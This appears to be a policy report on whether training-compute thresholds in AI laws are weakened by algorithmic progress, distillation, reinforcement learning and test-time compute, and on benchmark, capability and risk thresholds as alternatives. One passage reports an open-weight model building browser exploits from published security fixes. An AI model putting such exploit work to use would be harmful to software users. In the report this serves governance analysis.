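Scale dependence is a problem for using a historical value of T in the erosion formula. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the progress they reconstructed, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Developers had made both changes before the first compute thresholds existed, and they can't make them again. A legislature that set a threshold in 2023 needs to know how much methods have improved since then.

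Estimates of algorithmic progress can depend heavily on which model design is used as the baseline. In one example from the same study, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but shows no yearly gain when compared with ordinary Transformers, because its advantage over them stays at about twofold. Davidson guesses that AI companies avoid most of this distortion by measuring progress every few months, and he wants them to publish the data. Lawmakers could rely on those figures more safely than on comparisons with designs that frontier developers no longer use.

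Better training data is another large part of the gain. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training roughly 44 times as efficient over six years.

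Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. They also think new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a measure of compute saved would not capture.

Converted into halving times, the language-model estimates give quite different erosion over two years:

| Estimate | Scale and period | T | Where a 10^26 line would need to be after 24 months |
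|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors | Published language models, 2012 to 2023 | 8 months | 1.25 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, leading scale | Extrapolated to 10^22 FLOP, 2012 to 2023 | About 11 months | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Patel and Han | 10^19 FLOP, 2019 to 2025 | About 13 months | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Small experiments, 2012 to 2023 | More than 20 months | Above 4.3 × 10^25 |

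All of the experiments used far less than 10^25 FLOP and relied on public methods, whereas the leading companies keep theirs secret. The experiments measured prediction error or performance on simple questions. Nobody has published a value of T for an ability such as helping to make a pathogen.

The compute needed to match existing abilities may also fall faster than new abilities appear. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out in *GATE*, a model of how AI could automate the economy, that effective compute does not distinguish between these two kinds of progress. How fast a threshold weakens depends only on the first kind, so estimates based on progress at the frontier could be too low.

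*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 article by the policy analyst Dean Ball in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, noted that models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks 18 months after GPT-4's release. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, compared with about 7 × 10^23 for an 8-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3 8B. This would put T, the time it takes for the compute needed to halve, below 5 months. But matching a model on some benchmarks is much easier than matching it at everything, and small models can learn from the outputs of larger ones, so this is better read as a lower limit on T than as an estimate.

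### Signs of faster progress in 2026

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures of AI capability. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Progress did not speed up on the fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

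These findings don't give a new value of T, because the extra ability did not come from efficiency alone. Developers were also using more compute for reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering.

OpenAI's record of pre-training loss, published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), bears more directly on training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

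If better algorithms caused the change, T is now much shorter than the historical estimates. But a bigger training run also lowers the loss, and we can't separate the two effects from the trend alone. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. If so, the steep trend reflects a company catching up and may not continue.

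Capability measures give some reason for caution. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report, METR noted on 5 December that two capability indexes do not show the same break. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

The flat part of OpenAI's record matters at least as much for compute thresholds as the steep part. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pre-training loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the move to reasoning models. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and the test sample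 was small. Even so, a value of T based on pre-training alone would have missed most of the improvement OpenAI's users saw.

### Ability from reinforcement learning

The European guidelines and SB 53 both count reinforcement learning compute toward their thresholds, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one used for pre-training.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pre-training losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ho and Berg (2025), cited by Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that the whole shift from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The European and American thresholds also differ by a factor of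 ten. If ordinary algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a given capability every 8 months, it would take 27 months to produce a tenfold gain.

Caputo anticipated much of this in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), arguing that the EU's threshold might not capture the real source of ability in reasoning models unless officials interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. The European Commission did so later that year, which addresses which operations to count but not the fact that some are worth more than others. Caputo also took seriously reports that pre-training was reaching its limits. OpenAI's record fits that view until late 2025, but the sharp improvement in 2026 does not.

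A limit on pre-training alone would push developers further toward reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Kaplan (2026) stresses that pre-training loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries about this shift because reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own. A threshold on total compute reduces the incentive to shift but doesn't remove it.

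### Ability from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer has a stronger "parent" model solve problems or write explanations, then trains a smaller "student" model to produce similar answers. The student benefits from the compute used to train the parent, but under the law very little of that compute counts toward the student's total.

Suppose a developer pre-trains a student model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 400 billion parameters then writes 100 billion tokens of worked answers, which takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the student on them takes about 2 × 10^22 more. Under the European guidelines, which count the generation of private synthetic data, the total is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. Distillation adds about 5 per cent to the student's count. The guidelines leave out the teacher's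 own training, which might have taken 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A student usually inherits only part of what its parent can do, and it may copy the style of an answer better than the reasoning behind it. But a regulator can't tell from the student's training compute how much it has inherited. Distillation also makes T depend on who trains the model, because a developer with access to a strong parent needs less compute than one without.

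### Ability from computation at the time of answering

Developers can also improve a model's answers without more training, by letting it reason for longer or by generating many attempts and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers straight away may take only 10^24 in one that uses more compute to answer. That hundredfold reduction is equivalent to more than four years of algorithmic progress with a T of 8 months. These figures are illustrative rather than measured, and the gain depends heavily on the task. Generating more attempts helps a lot when a program can check which one works, as with much computer code, and less when correct answers are hard to recognise.

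Counting the computation a model uses for reasoning towards its training total would not solve the problem. At two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens of reasoning. If training took 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred such attempts would add 2 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a millionth of the total, yet they may determine whether the model finds a serious flaw in a program. The computation across all users could eventually exceed the training run, but that figure would reflect how widely the model is used rather than what it can do for one determined person.

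The amount of compute used to run a model isn't fixed. A developer might find no dangerous ability when testing a model with little compute, but a customer might then run it with a thousand times as much. The software around the model also matters, since tools and lasting memory can turn a modest model into a capable agent.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

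### Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. He gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic had counted the FLOP. If a model's total is close to 10^26, a different counting method could put it on the other side of that line, and his statement doesn't show how close the totals are.

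If the statement is right, most of these models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, so releasing them does not trigger the reports those laws require for each new one. Anthropic still has company-level duties if it has trained even one model above the threshold. The European threshold could cover many of the same models, which is one reason the debate over moving the American threshold to 10^25 matters.

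The statement is also evidence that the threshold has weakened. Three years after the Biden administration chose 10^26 to cover the generation of models after GPT-4, a leading developer could release models much more capable than GPT-4 while keeping most of them below the threshold. Anthropic had already said in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below it.

Some models are probably far above the threshold. A rough outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* puts the training compute of Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model in spring 2026, at about 10^27 FLOP. The calculation assumes 200,000 to 300,000 chips, depending on the type, running for three months at 40 per cent of their peak speed. This is compatible with McCandlish's statement, which was about most models, not all.

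### Why the leaders may still meet new dangers first

Cheaper training helps large developers as well as small ones. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, reach a higher level for the same money.

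If three developers have large, medium and small budgets, the one with the largest budget will be the first to train a model with some new ability as methods improve. Further improvements bring that ability within reach of the medium developer and eventually the small one, but by then the largest has advanced further and may have discovered another. If a new ability is dangerous, regulators who watch the biggest spenders will probably see it first in those developers' models.

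Their model also includes cheaper hardware, which a FLOP threshold does not account for. The computing power that a dollar buys for AI has doubled about every two years. If the compute needed for an ability also halves every 8 to 12 months, its dollar cost halves every 6 to 8 months. The number of developers who can afford a dangerous ability therefore grows faster than the erosion formula alone implies.

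Gundlach and colleagues' results strengthen the case that leading developers stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues began by assuming that better algorithms benefit everyone equally, but if the benefits grow with scale, the largest developers gain the most. Pilz and colleagues also expected leading developers to widen their advantage by spending more and keeping their methods secret.

They make an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, such as recognising handwritten digits, where more compute eventually brings the leader almost nothing and everyone else catches up. They also make an exception for small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, and they think similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

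The hacking skills that led Anthropic and OpenAI to restrict their newest models in spring 2026 fit the prediction about leaders. If the estimate for Mythos is roughly right, its training compute was about ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one, so both thresholds were low enough to catch the first model with those skills.

A fixed threshold is less effective against the later spread of those skills. With a T of 8 to 12 months, the compute needed for an ability that first took 10^27 FLOP in spring 2026 would fall below 10^26 FLOP between mid-2028 and late 2029. Falling below 10^25 would take twice as long, so a 10^25 threshold would keep catching newly trained models with that ability for two to three years longer than a 10^26 threshold.

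Open-weight models suggest that abilities spread faster than this. By late 2026 the best of them trailed the leading closed models by only months. With a T of 8 to 12 months, better algorithms alone reduce the compute needed for an ability by only 30 to 40 per cent in six months. A developer six months behind must therefore be using more than half as much compute as the leader did, or getting part of its model's ability in some other way, such as distillation or more productive reinforcement learning. If it uses that much compute, a threshold that covers the leader's model will probably cover its model too. If it relies on other methods, its model could have much the same abilities and still fall below the threshold.

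Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare defences in the time between a leading developer's discovery of a dangerous ability and its wider spread. For example, the developer's model could find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A lag of months leaves little time for that, especially when the model that catches up has open weights.

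## Could benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities be the trigger instead?

Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold because it measures the operations used in training rather than what a model can do, which is the source of the danger. Lawmakers could measure ability directly instead. A benchmark threshold covers models that score above a set value on standard tests of general skill. A capability threshold covers models that can do something specific and dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Unlike a compute threshold, neither can trigger precautions before training begins.

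### Benchmarks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act already accepts benchmark scores as evidence. Under Article 51 (ai-act-law.eu), a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Commission can assess with tools that include benchmarks. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has them.

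Annex XIII lists seven criteria for the Commission to consider when it designates a model below the compute threshold. The first four, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The fifth is the model's results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks it can do without extra training, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use. The sixth is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it. The seventh is the number of registered individual users.

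The Act sets no pass mark for any benchmark and assigns no weights to its criteria. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, the procedure it would also use to change the 10^25 figure. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage in the Act, calls for thresholds and benchmarks that strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

### A formula from the Joint Research Centre

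One way for officials to turn test scores into a yes-or-no answer appears in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). The three wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and the Commission has not adopted it.

They ran 33 models on four public benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA-diamond has science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 has hard competition problems, and HumanEval has short programming tasks. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best spreads the models out. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single combination accounted for 69 per cent of the variation. If M,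 G, L and H are a model's results on the four tests, in the order above and written as fractions between 0 and 1, the combination is:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

The regulator chooses a reference model it considers borderline, and that model's score becomes the threshold. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example. GPT-4o's four results were 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, which give a combined score of about 0.99. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, reached that score.

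Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, just missed the threshold with 0.94. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, and four more correct answers would have put Mistral Large over the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues tested the method by adding random errors to the scores. Errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points reversed the order of only about 4 per cent of pairs of models. But the pairs most likely to swap are those with similar scores, and a threshold has to separate such a pair.

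In the same study, DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of its time, ranked third from last because it kept reaching its output limit before answering. The researchers flagged the result as broken, but a regulator that took it at face value would have exempted the model from testing.

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a companion study for the Joint Research Centre, addresses the earlier question of whether a model is general-purpose at all. It proposes measuring models in four areas: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. It rates how demanding each question is, so a result describes the difficulty a model can handle as well as the share of questions it got right.

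### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many more tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It borrows a technique from school examinations that lets examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is:

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI score. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all three values together from the results of every model on every benchmark.

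The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and other models are scored relative to those two. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, above the previous high of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A legislature could require testing for any model with an ECI of 150 or more, which would cover small models that reach that score with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. Three features of the index complicate this approach.

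Epoch AI refits its whole scale as results arrive, and it warns that this can change a model's score even when the model's own data haven't changed. In an earlier Epoch analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra at 166, three points below its November figure. Changes of this size don't matter to researchers, but they would matter a lot to a company whose model was two points below a legal threshold.

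A general score also hides differences between fields. In Lee's analysis, Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A tool for designing viruses would probably get no useful score, so an ECI threshold would miss the same specialised models that a compute threshold misses.

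Finally, a high score doesn't reliably mean that a model can do useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Saturation and leaked questions

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely differ. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 25 per cent on the test and a model at 150 should score 72 per cent. Models at 169 and 174 should score 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, so the test, which separated the models of 2025 well, is nearly useless for comparing those of late 2026.

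Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Legislation often takes that long to pass. Hobbhahn and colleagues would therefore drop a benchmark once the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its ceiling, and review the tests and the threshold every six months. In 2025 they already suspected that HumanEval, one of their four benchmarks, was saturated.

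Saturation is less of a problem for a fixed threshold than for a law meant to pick out the most advanced models, as the AI Act is. If a law covers every model that scores at least 70 per cent on a test, the test still separates models near 70 even when the best models all score 99.

Contamination, in which test questions and answers leak into a model's training data, causes a different error. Suppose a model would score 60 per cent on a test it had never seen, but it has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions. It gets all of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, for a total of 68 per cent. A harmless model can therefore cross the threshold. If the regulator uses the contaminated model as its reference for setting the threshold, the threshold is 8 points too high, and some models that the law should cover fall below it.

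Keeping the questions secret helps. Linford (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* that one widely followed ranking moved 60 per cent of its tests out of public view in October. But a developer can't check its own model against questions it can't see. For this reason, Hobbhahn and colleagues wanted public tests if providers were to assess themselves, with hidden questions as a check. The benchmark in the American federal review is classified, so developers have to guess whether they are covered.

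Some benchmarks are also badly made. Epoch AI reviewed eight in October 2026. It verified one, judged three to be flawed, and had too little information about the other four (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

### Prompts, tools and safeguards

The same model can get very different scores depending on how the tester runs it. Its score can rise if the tester asks it to reason step by step, gives it a calculator or a programming environment, or lets it try several times. Companies state these conditions when they publish scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, reports 74.2 per cent on a broad academic exam "with tools" and 41.3 per cent on a test of freelance work at "high effort".

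A legal threshold would need to fix the test conditions. Hobbhahn and colleagues require the model to reason step by step without seeing worked examples and, in most cases, to take each test three times. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, they require a small set of tools for running commands and editing files. Fixing the conditions makes scores comparable, but the official score may be well below what a determined user could get. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this because they only want to rank models, but it would be a serious flaw in a test of whether a model can help with a weapon.

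Safeguards further complicate the use of benchmark scores as a trigger. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of an earlier Anthropic model, reports that when the model's safety filters flagged a test question, testers using Anthropic's programming interface got a refusal. They could either count it as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. One tester found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8 per cent of the tasks. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured what a customer would get.

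The score without safeguards seems more relevant for deciding which models need safety testing, because the testing is meant to find out what could go wrong if the safeguards fail or someone steals the model. Using that score is also consistent with the European Commission's refusal to accept safeguards as grounds for exempting a model above 10^25 FLOP.

### Random error near the line

Even with fixed conditions, a score is only an estimate. If a test has n questions drawn from a large pool and a model can answer a proportion p of the pool, the standard error of its score is:

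√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model can answer 60 per cent of the questions in the pool, its score on a 600-question test has a standard error of 2 percentage points. About two-thirds of scores fall within 2 points of the true value, and about 95 per cent fall within 4.

Suppose the law requires full safety tests for every model whose true ability is 60 per cent or more, as measured by a benchmark with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a model whose true ability is 61 per cent has a 31 per cent chance of scoring under 60 and avoiding the tests.

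The regulator can reduce this by putting the screening line at 56, 4 points below the level it cares about. The same model is now 5 points, or two and a half standard errors, above the line and falls under it only 0.6 per cent of the time. The price is that more harmless models have to take the full tests:

| True ability | Chance of full tests with the line at 60 | Chance with the line at 56 |
|---|---|---|
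| 61 (should be tested) | 69% | 99.4% |
| 57 (harmless) | 7% | 69% |
| 52 (harmless) | Under 0.01% | 2% |

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many models fall just below the threshold and how much the full tests cost. A longer test also helps, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

Retesting can make the problem worse. If a developer may run three versions of the test and report the lowest score, the model with a true ability of 61 will score under 60 at least once about two-thirds of the time. The rules therefore have to specify in advance which result counts.

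### How companies define dangerous capabilities

Like compute, general benchmarks measure how able a model is and leave the regulator to infer how dangerous it might be. A capability threshold is based on tests for specific dangerous abilities. Bogaart and colleagues describe one such test. Software makers publish security fixes before every user has installed them, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what flaw it repairs. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, the fixes for six recent versions of the Firefox browser in an isolated environment. Without human help, it built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer, for about $1,000 per version. It failed against Chrome, though the researchers thought better prompting might change that.

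A result like this is much easier to interpret than a score of 174, but it is hard to decide in advance which results should count as too dangerous. The largest AI companies have tried to do this in voluntary safety frameworks, which the American state laws now require large developers to publish.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion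 in damage, so a model could fall below a company's own threshold and still pose a catastrophic risk under state law.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels", which cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and models that might undermine human control. The company also sets earlier alert thresholds, so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.

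Anthropic used to have the most rule-like framework. Its numbered AI Safety Levels tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards, but the company changed this approach in February 2026.

| Company | Framework | What happens when a model reaches the line |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | High capability requires safeguards before release; Critical also requires them during development |
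| Google DeepMind | Version 3, September 2025 | The company applies security and release measures suited to the level |
| Anthropic | Version 3.4, July 2026 | The company publishes a broader assessment of risk; some of the stricter measures are recommendations for the whole industry |

Companies mostly use these thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, but a testing law has to specify which models must be tested. The companies test first and compare the results with the thresholds afterwards, which they can do because they have already chosen to test all their leading models.

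### A hacking threshold from scenario to decision

OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity shows how the steps connect. The threat scenario is an attack on well-defended systems, such as those that run a power grid. Such attacks normally require a team of specialists and a lot of time, which limits how many people can attempt them. A model that did the specialists' work would remove that limit.

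Based on this scenario, the framework rates a model as Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

The model is then tested in two stages. Automated evaluations first measure stand-ins for the dangerous ability, such as solving hacking puzzles. If the results suggest that the model may have crossed the threshold, specialists can examine it more closely. An internal safety group then weighs the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership, who make the decision.

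The framework leaves plenty of room for judgement because it puts no numbers on words such as "many" and "well-defended". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical analysis, points out that the framework gives no details of the tests and had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model would need.

In August 2026, after running evaluations over a few days and consulting experts, OpenAI had to apply this threshold to Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, concluded that the company "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

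OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed the threshold, but it did not find that Astra had done so. A law that applied only to models proven to be dangerous would therefore place no obligations on a developer in this position. Lawmakers could instead cover any model whose developer can't rule out the danger, so that uncertainty would lead to more testing.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that such thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of its members' frameworks, although that difficulty is also a convenient argument against binding rules.

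### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to apply stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

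Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The map from capabilities to safeguards is now mainly a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic itself publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses a model's capabilities together with how people could misuse it and the safeguards in place. In some circumstances, outside experts must review the report.

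Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The first was that governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. The second was that one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later levels, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers. The third, which bears directly on testing laws, was that the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

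Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that their biological risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high, because answering questions about a pathogen is much easier than growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

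Anthropic's account should be treated with some caution, because the company benefits commercially from a policy that is less likely to force it to stop. A later revision clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. Even so, the problem with the tests looks real, because OpenAI kept its thresholds and reached a similarly uncertain answer about Astra six months later.

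A partial solution is to apply the stricter safeguards whenever it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons, and found the burden reasonable. A law that only requires tests could be at least as cautious, since an unnecessary test does less damage than an unnecessary ban.

### Testing to find out whether testing is required

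A capability threshold for mandatory testing is circular because the law applies only to models with a dangerous ability, and the developer has to test a model to learn whether it has that ability. A developer that does no tests could truthfully say it knows of no reason to test. The US chemical law had a similar defect for decades because the Environmental Protection Agency needed some evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide it.

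The usual answer is to require a cheap screen of many models, followed by full tests of those that don't clearly fail it. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose three steps, with percentages they describe as illustrative:

1. The developer runs MMLU-Pro. A model that scores below 65 per cent is out.
2. The rest take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, where low scores of under 40 and 45 per cent respectively also end the process.
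3. The remaining models take the more expensive tests, including programming tasks in which they act as agents, and the developer calculates the overall score.

The first step would remove 19 of the 33 models in the study's data and none of the nine that reached GPT-4o's score. It costs developers very little, because most already run MMLU-Pro. The authors suggest treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days.

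A made-up example shows how much a screen can save. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, 10 of which are dangerous, and full tests cost $1 million a model. Testing everything costs $200 million. A screen that costs $5,000 a model and flags 95 per cent of the dangerous models and 15 per cent of the harmless ones sends about 38 models on to full tests. The total cost falls to about $39 million, but the screen misses one dangerous model every two years on average.

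A model that the screen wrongly clears never reaches the later tests, so the screen has to be the more cautious of the two stages. It also has to measure something related to the danger. A model that designs proteins but can't answer exam questions would score poorly on MMLU-Pro, so a screen based on that benchmark would clear it. A regulator worried about biological risks needs a screen for biological capabilities, and probably a separate one for hacking.

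Anthropic's experience with biology suggests another limit, which is that a cheap screening test is useful only while some models fail it and can skip full testing. Once every leading model passes, their developers all have to run the full tests, which may take months and give no clear answer.

Compute can serve as an even cheaper first stage, as Heim and Koessler recommended, because measuring it requires no tests. Benchmarks could then catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses, but only if the law also applies them to models below that threshold. If developers have to run benchmarks only on models that cross 10^25 FLOP, the results can exempt some of those models from the requirements but can't extend the requirements to others.

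### Thresholds set by risk

Capability thresholds still leave open how much danger is too much. Regulators in other industries, such as nuclear power and aviation, often set a risk threshold, which limits the probability of a given amount of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered two ways to apply this idea to AI. A developer could estimate a model's risk and compare it with the limit, or use the limit to work out which capabilities would be too dangerous and then test for those. They mainly favoured the second for now, because nobody can estimate AI risks reliably.

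An invented example shows how the second way works. Suppose society will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a mass poisoning by amateurs. Suppose also that twenty groups attempt one each year, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 5,000 (20 × 1/100,000). A model that made each group five times as likely to succeed would raise the risk to the limit. The capability threshold is therefore a fivefold increase in an amateur's chance of success, which researchers can try to measure by comparing people who have the model with people who don't.

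The calculation lets other people see and dispute the reasoning behind a threshold. It also shows that the answer depends heavily on the number of attempts a year, which nobody knows to within a factor of five. If there are 100 attempts instead of 20, the risk is already at the limit and no increase is acceptable.

### What experts think, and who should judge the results

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about all these kinds of threshold in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In September and October 2024, 166 of the 379 people invited from academia, government, companies and civil society rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

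| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| There should be risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| There should be training compute thresholds | 0.28 |
| Compute should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
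| A system over a risk threshold should face a strict rule, such as a ban on release | 0.00 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts preferred capability thresholds to compute thresholds, although they thought the available tests weren't good enough for capability thresholds to work well. They were lukewarm about having compute thresholds at all, but more favourable to using compute as a first filter, which is how most defenders of compute thresholds propose using it.

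On that second question, experts from private companies slightly opposed using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny, with an average of −0.17, while everyone else supported it, with an average of 0.79. Only about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for private companies, so the exact gap is uncertain. Schuett and colleagues also warn that they never asked whether thresholds were a good idea. The experts answered before most of the events of 2025 and 2026, including Anthropic's change of policy.

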